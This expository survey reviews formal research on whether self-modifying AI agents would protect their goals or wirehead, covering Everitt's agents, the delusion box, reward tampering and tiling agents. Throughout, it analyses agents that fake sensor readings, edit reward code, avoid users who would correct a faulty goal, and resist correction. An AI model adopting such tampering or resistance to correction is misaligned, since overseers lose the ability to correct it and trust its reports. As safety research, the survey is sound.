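This agent scores everything with its present utility function, as its designers wanted, but it predicts the future as though it will always follow its present policy, and so overlooks that a modified version of itself would act differently.

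The realistic agent maximises

Eₙ[ u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + … ]

It also scores everything with its present utility function, and it predicts that its future self will act on whatever goals it has then.

The chess agent from the introduction, which can type a command that changes its utility function to "return 1", illustrates these differences. Its original utility function is the latest reward. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the agent earns an average of 0.5 per step when it plays well, but 0.1 when it no longer cares about the game and moves arbitrarily. Suppose also, as in the model, that it can change its utility function in the same step as it makes a good move.

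| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects its later moves from | Keeping its goal | Switching to "return 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goals | Its present policy | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its future policy | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent switches because a score of 1 at every step adds up to 10. The ignorant agent sees no difference because it predicts that it will keep playing well either way. The realistic agent keeps its goal because it expects switching to earn 0.5 for its present move and 0.1 for each later move, a total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4.

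Switching scores 1.4 on the performance measure for all three agents. Only the realistic agent correctly forecasts what would happen.

### Why the theorems hold

Theorem 14, on hedonistic agents, shows that for any history, the policy of always choosing "return 1" scores at least as high by the hedonistic formula as any other policy. No policy can get more than 1 at any step, so none can total more than 1/(1 − γ), and the self-modifying policy gets exactly that.

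In this result, the agent gets its maximum whatever it does on the chessboard, so after changing its goal it has no reason to play well. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether it would then resist being shut down or not care.

Better foresight would not stop the hedonistic agent from changing its goals. Everitt and colleagues note that an equivalent theorem holds if the agent correctly predicts that its future self will act differently, which means using Eₙ instead of Eₚ in the formula. The agent could know that the change would make it a terrible chess player and make it anyway, because it doesn't judge the future by chess. This weakens the case that intelligence alone would lead an agent to protect its goals.

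The theorem about ignorant agents (Theorem 15) compares two policies that differ only in the modification they make at one point. The agent expects its present policy to pick every later action, however it modifies itself, and its predictions about the environment don't depend on its modifications either. So it predicts the same future under both policies, scores that future the same way, and values the policies equally.

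An ignorant agent might therefore never touch its goals, or it might pick a ruinous modification on any given step, since it breaks ties arbitrarily. Everitt and colleagues see self-damage, such as breaking its own circuits, as the main danger for it. They think that designers who treat the agent as separate from its environment will typically build agents of this kind. They add that an agent whose model of the world includes self-modification could still, in principle, choose by the ignorant formula. Knowing that edits change its behaviour protects the agent only if it uses that knowledge to value its options.

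The same tie also affects self-improvement, though Everitt and colleagues do not discuss this. Just as an ignorant agent sees no loss in a modification that would ruin its planning, it sees no gain in one that would improve it, so it has no motive to change the way it makes decisions for the better. It could still build a separate, more capable machine, which would count as part of the environment.

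Theorem 16, about realistic agents, is the one that supports Omohundro. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal according to the original utility function.

The proof is by induction. The initial policy is optimal by assumption. Suppose the agent's policy at some step is still optimal, and the agent is considering a successor that would act badly, by the original standard, after some possible observation. Choosing the original policy instead would do at least as well after every observation and strictly better after that one. Because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero, the successor has a strictly lower expected value, and an agent following an optimal policy would not choose it. The next policy is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

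This closes the gap in Hibbard's result, because every option that ties for best is harmless, so the agent can break ties arbitrarily. The agent may still modify itself, for example by switching to code that runs faster and behaves in essentially the same way. Its designers don't have to write a penalty for self-modification into its utility function.

Everitt and colleagues admit that part of this is close to true by definition, because they measure performance by the original utility function, taking the effects of modifications into account, and define a realistic agent as one that maximises this measure. The proof's main contribution is to show that the protection lasts through many rounds of modification. The argument that goals would drift a little with each rewrite until they became trivial therefore does not apply to an agent that meets the theorem's conditions.

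### What the theorems assume

Theorem 16 assumes an agent that knows what its modifications will do. The refusal Yudkowsky describes likewise applies only to changes the agent would make "knowingly". *Preference stability* concedes that less advanced agents may not understand which edits or successors lead to which outcomes. Such an agent might want an improvement that keeps its goals intact but be unable to identify one.

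An agent like that could still refuse to improve itself, because a rewrite might scramble its goals. Suppose a rewrite would raise the chess agent's average reward from 0.5 to 0.9 if it worked, but leave it at 0.1 if it scrambled the agent's goals. If the agent ignores the resources needed to make the change, it will accept when the chance of failure is below 50%. If it already earns 0.9 and the rewrite would bring it to 0.95, with failure still leaving it at 0.1, it will accept only when the chance of failure is below about 6%. The better the agent already is, the more certain it has to be that its goals will survive. An agent that cares about its goals could therefore stop improving itself as well, which is a motivational defeater in Chalmers's sense.

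The theorems also describe perfectly rational agents. The realistic agent in Theorem 16 starts with an optimal policy, so it has nothing to gain from becoming a better planner. Everitt and colleagues defend this by treating perfect rationality as the point that increasing intelligence approaches. But the machines that matter for an intelligence explosion haven't reached that point, and the theorem doesn't cover them directly. Hibbard's framework leaves out the agent's physical implementation for similar reasons. He expects that an agent might well modify its hardware to gain computing power or observe the world better, but his proof doesn't cover such changes.

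Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent's beliefs and utilities don't depend on its modifications, so the world cannot react to the agent's goals. An agent may have good reasons to change its goals if others can read them and treat it accordingly.

The guarantee in Theorem 16 covers only the situations that the agent's own choices lead to. It allows the chess agent to replace its program with one that can't handle a certain opening, provided the agent would never play that opening. But if a faulty component or a human operator made the opening move on its behalf, the agent might play badly from then on.

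Everitt and colleagues also list problems that arise because the realistic agent keeps its original goal. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. Some designers plan to start an agent with a rough utility function and let it learn a better one. A realistic agent would judge that change by the rough version, so it would rewrite itself to stop learning.

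Exploration raises a similar problem. Designers often make an agent try actions that look inferior so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world. These experiments usually lower its expected utility, so a realistic agent may edit them out. It might then miss discoveries that would have made it more capable, in which case protecting its goals would slow its improvement.

The largest gap is that the agent can still corrupt its reward. Theorem 16 shows only that the chess agent will keep wanting that reward, whether or not it actually wins games.

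### Which premise fails, and for whom

Theorem 16 assumes two of the argument's premises in their strongest form. The realistic agent can set its goal to anything at any time, and doing so takes no effort or resources, yet it does not change it. The argument fails because it also assumes that the agent values success whatever produces it. For goals, this means that the agent would count satisfying a replacement goal as success, and the realistic agent doesn't. The premise that every relevant system would prefer easy satisfaction also fails for goal self-modification, provided that someone can build one capable agent close enough to the realistic kind.

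The argument holds for hedonistic agents. Yampolskiy suggested that an agent might see its overall aim as fulfilling goals in general, whatever they are. This is very close to the hedonistic formula, and Theorem 14 supports his argument for such an agent. Once the agent has chosen "return 1", no further improvement can raise its score, so the premise that a satisfied agent has no reason to improve also holds.

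Omohundro's claim about almost all self-improving systems is therefore too broad. *AI prediction case study 5*, an appraisal of his thesis, observes that he puts all utility-maximising agents into one category and expects them to behave similarly. The three chess agents start with the same utility function and each maximises an expected total, but only one reliably protects its goal. Everitt and colleagues conclude that Omohundro's drive works only if the agent can anticipate the consequences of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function.

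They don't think designers would get this right by default. They think people who neglect the possibility of self-modification are likely to build hedonistic or ignorant agents, and that reinforcement learning tends to produce hedonistic ones because it rewards an agent at every step. But their three agents are idealised, and most existing machines don't calculate the value of editing their own goals. Which of the three best describes a particular machine depends on how its developers designed and trained it.

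The ignorant agent matters little to an intelligence explosion driven by self-rewriting, because it sees no gain in a better version of itself. Only agents that foresee how an edit will change their behaviour could deliberately improve their own decision-making. A hedonistic agent with that foresight would still choose "return 1" as soon as the command became available. A realistic agent would keep improving itself for as long as it could tell that the improved version would still want to win at chess.

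## Would an agent that plans with a model of the world fake its own success?

An agent can keep its goal and still cheat. The chess agent that protects its goal of earning reward could alter the chessboard program to report a win after every move. Critics of the wireheading argument reply that an agent with a good model of the world would recognize that the win was fake. It would, but whether that would deter it depends on what its utility function measures.

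### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave the problem a formal shape in 2011. They imagine an agent that receives every observation through a device it can program. The inner environment, where things actually happen, produces an observation oᵉ. The delusion box then turns it into the observation o that reaches the agent:

o = d(oᵉ)

With each action, the agent does something to the inner environment and gives the box a program d to run. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. A cleaning robot could program it to replace every camera image with a picture of a clean floor. The box stands for any means by which an agent controls its own inputs, such as putting a photograph on a lens or rewiring hardware.

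Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it, but it helps to show what an agent would do if intelligence were not a limit. Ring and Orseau kept this planning method and varied what the agent values and how it weights the future.

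Their reinforcement-learning agent values the reward in its latest observation, a number between 0 and 1. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that a box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it doesn't use one. Programming the box to output a constant reward of 1 is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P)·1, which generously assumes that honest work would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

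P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that earns an average reward of 0.6 from honest work will use the box by the time it is about 71% sure that the box exists. At an average of 0.95, the threshold is about 95%. Doing well at the task can delay the cheating, but the threshold stays below 100% as long as honest work earns less than the maximum reward.

The goal-seeking agent has a goal written into its utility function, but it judges whether it has reached that goal from its observations alone. It scores once, when it reaches the goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose honest work would take 10 steps and a string of 3 fake observations would also satisfy the goal. The box is then the better option if P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, which is less than 1%.

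The prediction-seeking agent scores whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It uses the box to feed itself a predictable sequence, because it would keep making wrong predictions about the real world.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers intended. It wants observations that rule out as many possible worlds as it can, and it learns nothing about the inner environment from the output of a box that it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau argue that it would not use the box consistently, and suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine. Hibbard considers it too specialised, since people will want agents for many jobs.

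Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments", and Hibbard remarks that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. He doesn't list the gaps, but two are easy to find. First, Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be confident about the box, and an agent that stopped exploring early might never become confident enough for the argument to hold. Second, they argue only about a knowledge-seeking agent that already knows its true environment, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly. This second gap weakens the conclusion that knowledge-seekers would avoid the box more than the conclusion that reward-seekers would use it.

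### Better prediction finds the box sooner

All four of these agents plan with an extraordinarily good model, and three of them use the box. Hibbard notes that the argument still holds if the agent relies on the single most probable model of its environment instead of weighing all of them. According to the wiki article *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had argued before the box was proposed that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

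If an agent values the reward signal itself, a more accurate model of the world will only help it cheat, because the agent will notice the opportunity sooner and carry out the plan more reliably.

Protecting the goal doesn't help either. Ring and Orseau point out that even Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would be free to use the delusion box, because using it leaves the utility function unchanged.

### Scoring the history

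Daniel Dewey proposed a remedy in *Learning What to Value*, also from 2011. His "observation-utility maximizer" receives no reward and instead uses its own utility function to score whole histories of actions and observations. It picks the action whose predicted histories score highest.

In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Dewey considers what would happen if this agent tampered with its own sensors. The agent's history would contain evidence of the tampering, and a properly designed utility function would stop relying on later sensor readings. The cleaning robot, for example, could sweep three times and then see a clean floor, or tape a photograph of a clean floor to its lens and see the same image. A utility function that depends only on images, like that of Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, has to score the two histories equally. A function that also depends on actions can give the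 second history a zero.

This remedy depends heavily on the reward function being "properly designed". Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, show that if some fixed way of behaving reliably does a task, there is a history-based reward function that avoids the problem. It rewards the agent only for as long as the agent has behaved in exactly that way. But a designer who could write down the right behaviour could program it directly. A useful reward function would have to recognise both ways of succeeding and ways of tampering that its designer never thought of.

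### Scoring the modelled world

Hibbard responded to the delusion box by basing utility on the agent's model of its environment. The agent infers a model from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the world according to that model. Observations still keep the model accurate, but the agent no longer scores them directly.

His simpler example is easier to follow if we picture its hidden variable as a lamp. The lamp keeps its state for four steps and then switches on or off at random. At each step the agent guesses what the lamp will do next and scores 1 if it is right. It sees the lamp through a sensor whose reading it can overwrite.

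If utility depended on the sensor's reading, the agent would make the reading match its guess and score 1 every time. Hibbard instead makes utility depend on the lamp's state in the agent's model. By watching, the agent can predict the lamp on three steps out of four and has an even chance of guessing right on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it kept overwriting the reading, it would lose track of the lamp and average only 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone. The two cases differ only in the utility function, which is enough to reverse the agent's choice.

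The agent has to experiment to learn that there is a lamp behind the reading. If it uses the box to overwrite the reading for a step or two and then stops, the reading goes back to its earlier value. Something other than the reading must have stored that value, so the model needs a separate variable for the lamp.

The formal version has two steps. The agent picks the model q that best explains its history h, which is the one with the highest

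P(h | q) · ρ(q)

where ρ(q) is a prior probability that favours simple models. The utility of the history is then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

summed over the possible sequences z of hidden states in the model. An agent that blinds itself becomes less sure which z is the real one, and so less able to choose actions that suit it.

In Hibbard's other example, the agent has to match a variable that it never sees. The environment has three on/off variables, and the agent sees two of them. Its readings repeat in a cycle of seven steps, but two on/off variables have only four combinations, so the agent can infer that there is a third. At every step there is a 1% chance that one variable flips, which disrupts the cycle. An agent that keeps watching can always be right, because the hidden variable repeats what a visible one showed a step earlier. Under Hibbard's rules, an agent that blinded itself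 would be right only about 66% of the time after 100 steps, and its accuracy would keep falling towards 50%.

The 1% matters because, as Hibbard concedes, an agent with an accurate model of a perfectly predictable environment would not need to keep looking, so it would lose nothing by blinding itself. He also acknowledges that he shows all this by example and does not prove it for a broad class of agents. Everitt and Hutter later proved the general point for utility functions that don't depend on the condition of the agent's sensors.

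### Learning the goal from reward

Someone still has to write the utility function. Dewey suggested letting the agent learn it. The agent starts with a pool of candidate utility functions, each with a probability that depends on what has happened so far. It scores a possible future with every candidate, weighting each score by how probable that candidate would be if the future happened. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* argues that this rules out ordinary wireheading, because the agent revises the probabilities by calculation and there is no physical mechanism for it to tamper with. But the agent can still interfere with the evidence it uses to update the probabilities.

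Everitt and Hutter demonstrate this with a chess agent that learns its goal from reward. The agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that it is worth +1. It can choose between a lost position and a neutral one, which it knows is worth 0, and it can fix its reward sensor at any value. If it loses on purpose and fixes the sensor at 1, it will conclude that losing is worth +1, because it treats a reward of 1 as impossible if losing is worth −1. It therefore values this plan at 1 and the neutral position at 0, so it chooses to lose.

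This is no accident of the numbers. Any candidate that survives the evidence must assign the state exactly the reward r that the agent received, so the weighted average always comes out as

Σ C(u | s, r) · u(s) = r

where C(u | s, r) is the probability of candidate u after the agent receives reward r in state s. An agent that learns its goal in this way is mathematically the same as one that simply maximises reward.

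In Everitt and Hutter's solution, value reinforcement learning, the agent can predict both what its sensor will report and what an honest judge would award, given its uncertainty about the goal. When the sensor is accurate, the two predictions agree. For the rigged loss, the agent is certain that the sensor will report 1, but it thinks an honest judge would have only a 1/3 chance of awarding 1. The agent may take only actions for which the two predictions agree in every state the action might lead to. With this restriction, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

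The agent can still learn from the rewards it gets. The restriction only stops it from choosing an action because it is bound to push the agent's beliefs in a convenient direction. Nobody has to list the forms of tampering in advance or find the part of a neural network that represents the sensors.

The test used a toy model with 20 states, which combined five real situations with four sensor conditions (accurate, inverted, stuck at the lowest reward, and stuck at the highest). The ordinary reward agent always picked a state with the sensor stuck at the highest reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with accurate sensors.

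The theory covers an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward. It also requires the two predictions to agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and Everitt and Hutter only sketch how a designer could ensure this. They leave combining the theory with self-modification as an open question, so their result doesn't yet establish what a self-improving AI would do.

### Two places to tamper

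A reward comes from a program, called the reward function, that turns information about the world into a number. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with this program, as when an AI edits its scoring code, from tampering with its inputs, as when a robot tapes a photograph over its camera.

They analyse both with causal influence diagrams, which show the agent's actions, the states of the world and the rewards, with arrows for causal influence. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and this would raise its reward. It can have such a goal only if arrows lead from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. A path shows only that the goal is possible, so a diagram can rule out a reason to tamper but cannot prove that there is one.

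In one of their examples, an agent on a grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. The reward function has one setting for rocks and one for diamonds, each either +1 or −1, and at first it wrongly rewards rocks. The agent can flip a setting by standing on a certain tile. If it visits the user's tile, the user corrects both settings.

| Agent | How it scores future states | What it does |
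|---|---|---|
| Standard | With the reward function in force at the time | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, foresees changes | With the present reward function | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Current function, ignores changes | With the present reward function | Doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds |

Everitt and colleagues call the second and third designs current-RF optimisation (RF stands for reward function) and trace the idea to Schmidhuber. Neither agent gains by rewriting the program, because each evaluates the result with the present version. The agent that foresees changes is the realistic agent of the earlier theorems, and it protects a faulty goal as firmly as a good one. The agent that ignores changes plans as though it will always pursue its present goal, so it has no reason to avoid correction.

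But planning with the current reward function doesn't stop an agent from tampering with that function's inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent and the reward function see only four squares at a time, and the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. This doesn't change the reward function, so an agent that plans with the current one would still do it.

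This trick has a drawback for the agent if it needs the same camera to find its way around. If the reward function has a separate sensor, the agent can corrupt that sensor and still see, so it has a stronger motive to tamper. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent is in this position, because it replaces only the reward number and still receives everything else from the world.

Everitt and colleagues protect the inputs with belief-based rewards, an idea adapted from Hibbard, in which the reward function scores the agent's beliefs about the world. They conclude that an agent that combines these with current-RF optimisation, and ignores future changes to its reward function, would have no instrumental goal to tamper with the program or its inputs. They assume, among other things, that the reward function and the agent's model affect the world only through the agent's actions. They propose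 turning these principles into practical algorithms next and testing them where tampering is possible.

Everitt and colleagues also analyse agents that treat what users tell them as evidence about the intended reward function. Such an agent has a motive to make the evidence more informative, but not to falsify it. This is mostly welcome, though they note that it might include forcefully interrogating the user. The agent also depends on the designer's assumptions about how users behave, which may fit honest users but not data that the agent has corrupted.

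### Pointing a goal at the world

Defining utility over the state of the world is not enough to prevent wireheading. In Everitt and Hutter's counterexample, utility is the reward that the agent's sensor reports, which is a function of the world's state because that state includes the sensor. An agent with this utility function would corrupt its sensor. To avoid this, the function must not depend on the part of the world that carries the reward signal.

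If the utility function almost completely ignores the sensor, the agent is almost safe. Suppose corrupting the sensor can change the utility of any state by at most 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent will then prefer faking success to achieving it only if real success would add no more than 0.05 to its utility.

A goal that the agent learns from reward is harder to get right. As long as nobody tampers with the camera, "the floor is clean" and "the camera reports a clean floor" are true at the same times, so the agent can't tell from the reward which one is the goal. Everitt and Hutter note that a utility function that values the reported reward is always consistent with that reward, even when the sensor is wrong. Rewards alone can therefore never rule out that utility function. Its prior probability has to be low enough that it never has much influence on the agent's choices.

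Hibbard's approach faces a related difficulty, because the designer must define the goal before the agent has learned its model. The designer describes something, perhaps with text or images, and the agent looks for a match in the model it has learned. In the example with the hidden variable, the description was "the environment variable that is not observed", and only one variable fitted. Hibbard acknowledges that a description might match nothing, or several things. He thinks the method can't work in an environment the designer knows nothing about, but should work in the physical world.

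His more realistic example is an agent that scores 1 when a man called John Smith is healthy. A good model of the world might contain both Smith's health and his medical record. If the designer's examples came from accurate records, the examples would fit both. An agent that took the record as its goal would have an incentive to edit it.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, concedes that his method needs an accurate model, but argues that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. That is a fair reply about inaccurate models, but the agent that edits Smith's record may have an excellent one. It can predict both Smith's health and what his record will show, but it wrongly values the record instead of his health. Becoming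 more intelligent wouldn't correct this, because nothing is wrong by the agent's own standard.

Even a goal that refers to the right thing can stop doing so when the model changes. Everitt and colleagues describe two models that represent the same belief in opposite orders. Suppose the cleaning robot's model stores the probability that the floor is clean, followed by the probability that it is dirty, and its reward function returns the first number. If the floor is probably dirty, the model stores (0.1, 0.9) and the reward is 0.1. If retraining reverses the order, the model stores (0.9, 0.1) for the same floor, and the unchanged reward function returns 0.9.

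A self-improving AI would revise its model of the world often, and its reward function might not apply correctly to the new model. If the AI foresees this problem, it may have a motive to keep its old model, which would hold back its improvement. It could instead translate its reward function each time it changed its model, but every translation would have to be right. An agent that ignores future changes has no motive to interfere with its model, but it also has no motive to check that its reward function still applies correctly to the new one.

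Yampolskiy calls the general problem an ontological crisis, in which an agent learns something that makes its old goal incompatible with its new picture of the world. He suggests that a clever agent might deliberately cause one to disable part of its reward mechanism. An agent that judges the change by its present goal would have no reason to do that, but one that judges it by the goal it would have afterwards might.

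Belief-based rewards can also fail without any tampering or change of model. If the reward function wrongly counts some of the agent's beliefs as success, the agent has a motive to bring about situations that lead to those beliefs. For example, if the function checks only for dirt on the floorboards, the cleaning robot can earn reward by hiding the dirt under the rug, even though it knows the dirt is there.

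### When a model-based agent refuses

A model-based agent will not fake its success if its utility function scores the modelled world and ignores the signal of success, and if its goal picks out the right thing in the model and still does so after the model changes. The agent must also be able to predict that tampering would change the signal but leave the world as it was. The wireheading argument assumes that the agent values the signal, whatever produces it, and this is false for such an agent. Better prediction then makes it less likely to fake success, because it recognises more of the possible fakes as worthless.

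Hibbard suggests that a model-based utility function might also motivate an agent to improve itself by increasing its ability to observe the environment, just as it motivated his example agents to keep observing it.

Nobody in this literature has shown how to meet these conditions in a capable, self-improving machine. Yampolskiy thinks it is not obvious how to tie a utility function to the real world, and he regards wireheading in such machines as an unsolved problem. But an agent that fails to meet the conditions won't necessarily wirehead. An agent whose goal is about John Smith's medical record can satisfy it with a false entry. If the goal is about his body weight instead, a false entry doesn't help, and the agent may go on becoming more capable in pursuit of something nobody wanted.

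## When would an agent change its goals or fail to protect them?

An agent that judges every change by its present goal will still change that goal if doing so serves it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists four situations in which this can happen. The agent may want to make an impression on others who can perceive its goals. Others may prefer it to have different goals. It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that acts out of compassion. Or part of its utility function may take more memory or computing time than it is worth.

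Under the storage exception, an agent deletes part of its goal when storing that part would lose more utility than it is expected to gain. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has a clause about how to value bent paperclips. Storing the clause lowers utility by 0.001 per step, and at each step the clause has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising utility by 5. The expected gain is only 0.0005 per step, so the agent deletes the clause. It keeps its main goal because deleting that would lose nearly all its expected utility.

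Of Bostrom's four cases, the agent with goals about its own goals comes closest to choosing goals because they are easy to satisfy. His human example is people who decide to have a child. They may not care much about children yet, but they expect to value the child for its own sake, and they may want to become people who do. An agent that wanted above all to have satisfied goals would behave much like the hedonistic chess agent. In the other three cases, the agent adopts a new goal because it helps achieve the old one, and a goal that is always satisfied rarely does that.

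### Goals that others can read

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that three conditions will usually have to hold before an AI changes its utility function. It must expect the change to lead to better outcomes by its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see its utility function at least in part.

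Their basic example is a promise. An AI offers Alice a reward that costs it 20 paperclips in return for help worth 100. Once she has helped, the AI gains nothing by paying, so Alice foresees that it won't pay and refuses to help. If the AI visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 50 paperclips, it will pay, Alice will help, and it will end up with 80 paperclips instead of none. The AI therefore does better by its original goal if it changes that goal.

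The best change to an agent's goals depends on the situation, and complete honesty can be a mistake. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the AI cannot lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so its silence will reveal a weak castle, which the attacker will destroy. If everyone knows that the AI can lie, the attacker never learns which castle it faces and only raids the fields. The AI then loses the fields every time, but that may be better than losing the castle half the time.

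A series of such changes can turn an agent against its original goal. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives both products equal weight. They then meet a more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Giving in serves their shared goal better than war, because the three together will make a huge number of thumbtacks. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although each change looked good according to the goal it had at the time.

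To prevent this, the AI could add a rule when it first changes its goal, forbidding any later change that is worse by its original goal. But the thumbtack maximiser would then trust it less, because the old goal would still partly control the AI's choices. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this problem because it assumes that the world doesn't react to an agent's goals.

None of this makes the shortcut more likely, because an AI that gives up part of its goal to gain allies or resources must stay capable to use them. Miller and colleagues consider an extreme case in which many equally advanced AIs compete for scarce resources and falling slightly behind means death. Each AI can gain a small advantage by giving more weight to being a good ally or a dangerous enemy, so the survivors end up with almost the same utility function, one that serves survival. These AIs would have lost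 their original goals but would still have strong reason to improve themselves. Miller and colleagues add that an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent in its environment would probably keep its goal, since it would not need to care how others treated it.

They consider wireheading as a possible further exception and reject it. If an AI sets its internal measure of progress to the maximum, they say, its goal was always to maximise that measure and we were wrong about it. This makes the theory consistent, but we can't use it to predict how many AIs will have such a goal.

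### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorems about goal protection assume perfect rationality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) adds four kinds of imperfection to Everitt and colleagues' self-modification model. The agent may make slightly worse choices than the best available, or it may choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or a discount factor that is too low.

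Only imperfect choice gets worse with time. Suppose an agent's choices always cost it at most ε (epsilon) in expected value, added up over the whole discounted future. A loss of δ (delta) that begins at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, so the agent may accept any modification for which

γᵗ⁻¹δ ≤ ε, which means δ ≤ ε / γᵗ⁻¹

The permitted loss therefore grows exponentially until it equals the maximum value the agent could achieve, which is 10 when γ is 0.9. If ε is 0.1, or 1% of that maximum, the agent's policy after 20 steps may be worse than the best one by about 0.82, counting only value from that step on. After 44 steps, the policy's value may be zero.

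An agent that has imperfect knowledge but always chooses the option it believes is best never agrees to a modification it believes is worse, so its errors don't build up. The table gives the worst cases for γ = 0.9 and small errors.

| What is slightly wrong | Most the agent can lose, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Its choices, by up to 0.1 in total value | 0.1 at first, rising to 10 after 44 steps |
| Its utility function, by up to 0.01 per step | 0.2 at any time |
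| Its probabilities, by up to 0.01 | About 1.7 at any time |
| Its discount factor | Depends on the size of the error, but does not grow |

Even the growing loss is small by the agent's own measure, because it comes late and the agent discounts it. But the loss matters to people who care about the distant future and gave the agent a discount factor only to make planning manageable.

Tětek and colleagues recover Everitt and colleagues' result by setting ε to zero. With any larger ε, the guarantee eventually runs out. Cutting the error tenfold, to 0.1% of the maximum, extends the guarantee only from 44 steps to 66. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99 and the original 1% error, keeps it for about 460 steps. Everitt and colleagues can fairly describe perfect rationality as a limit that intelligent agents approach, but their result protects a nearly perfect agent only for a limited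 time.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would decline this far. They assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time, and that nobody corrects it. They also leave open whether an agent that could reason explicitly about its own mistakes would be more reluctant to modify itself. The result gives no reason to expect a drift towards easier goals in particular. The agent might end up never doing anything, or working hard for something nobody wanted.

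### Trusting a successor by proof

An agent that understood these dangers would want some assurance before it rewrote itself or built a successor. The strictest assurance is a proof. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case in 2013 under the name "tiling agents", which are agents that approve the construction of further agents like themselves. *Tiling Agents*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, explains trust here as the ability to prove that whatever the later agents conclude will be true.

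Suppose a paperclip AI acts only when its proof system, T, proves the action serves its goal. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because a faster reasoner will find plans that the original hasn't thought of. So it needs a general proof that if T proves an action serves the goal, the action does serve it.

A result in mathematical logic, Löb's theorem, stands in the way. For any statement φ (phi):

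if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ

If φ is "melting down all the paperclips serves the goal" and the AI could prove that T is trustworthy about φ, T would also prove φ. The same holds for every other action, so a system that could prove its own trustworthiness in general would also prove that every action serves the goal. A sound system therefore can't prove its own trustworthiness in general, and the AI can't give its successor the approval it needs.

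The AI could instead build a successor that uses a weaker proof system, which T can prove trustworthy. But the successor would have to do the same with its own successor, and each generation could prove less than the one before, which makes this a poor basis for a long chain of improvements.

The obstacle affects only agents that insist on this kind of proof, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. Practical systems that rewrite themselves use test scores instead. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues including Schmidhuber, describes coding agents that edit their own code, with a search that favours versions that do well on programming benchmarks. The team found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement. The score measures how well the new version programs, not whether it still has the old one's goals. Löb's theorem therefore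 doesn't block such a system, but nothing protects the system's goals.

### Would an AI delay its own improvement?

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) gives a reason for caution besides proof. It argues that a more capable successor threatens an AI for the same reasons that a highly capable AI threatens people. Salib uses an AI's "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.

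An AI that makes paperclips might build a more capable AI to collect steel, and the new AI might take apart the computer that the first one runs on. Giving the new AI the same goal does not necessarily help. If each AI gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the new AI is a stronger competitor for the same metal.

The first AI could make itself and its successor use the same reward program, but Salib thinks this would fail too, because training may leave an AI with goals that were only correlated with reward. He cites an AI that learned to open chests in a simulated world where keys were always scarce. When testers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key, although the extra ones were useless. Similarly, an AI trained to make paperclips might come to value bending metal, while its successor, trained on the same rewards, might come to value casting it. Neither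 goal is written down in readable form, so the first AI cannot simply copy its own into the second.

So whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and passing its goals on to a more capable successor, which Salib calls alignment. He lists all six possible orders and roughly rates the danger each poses to humans.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger |
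|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without a pause | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can do both | Low |
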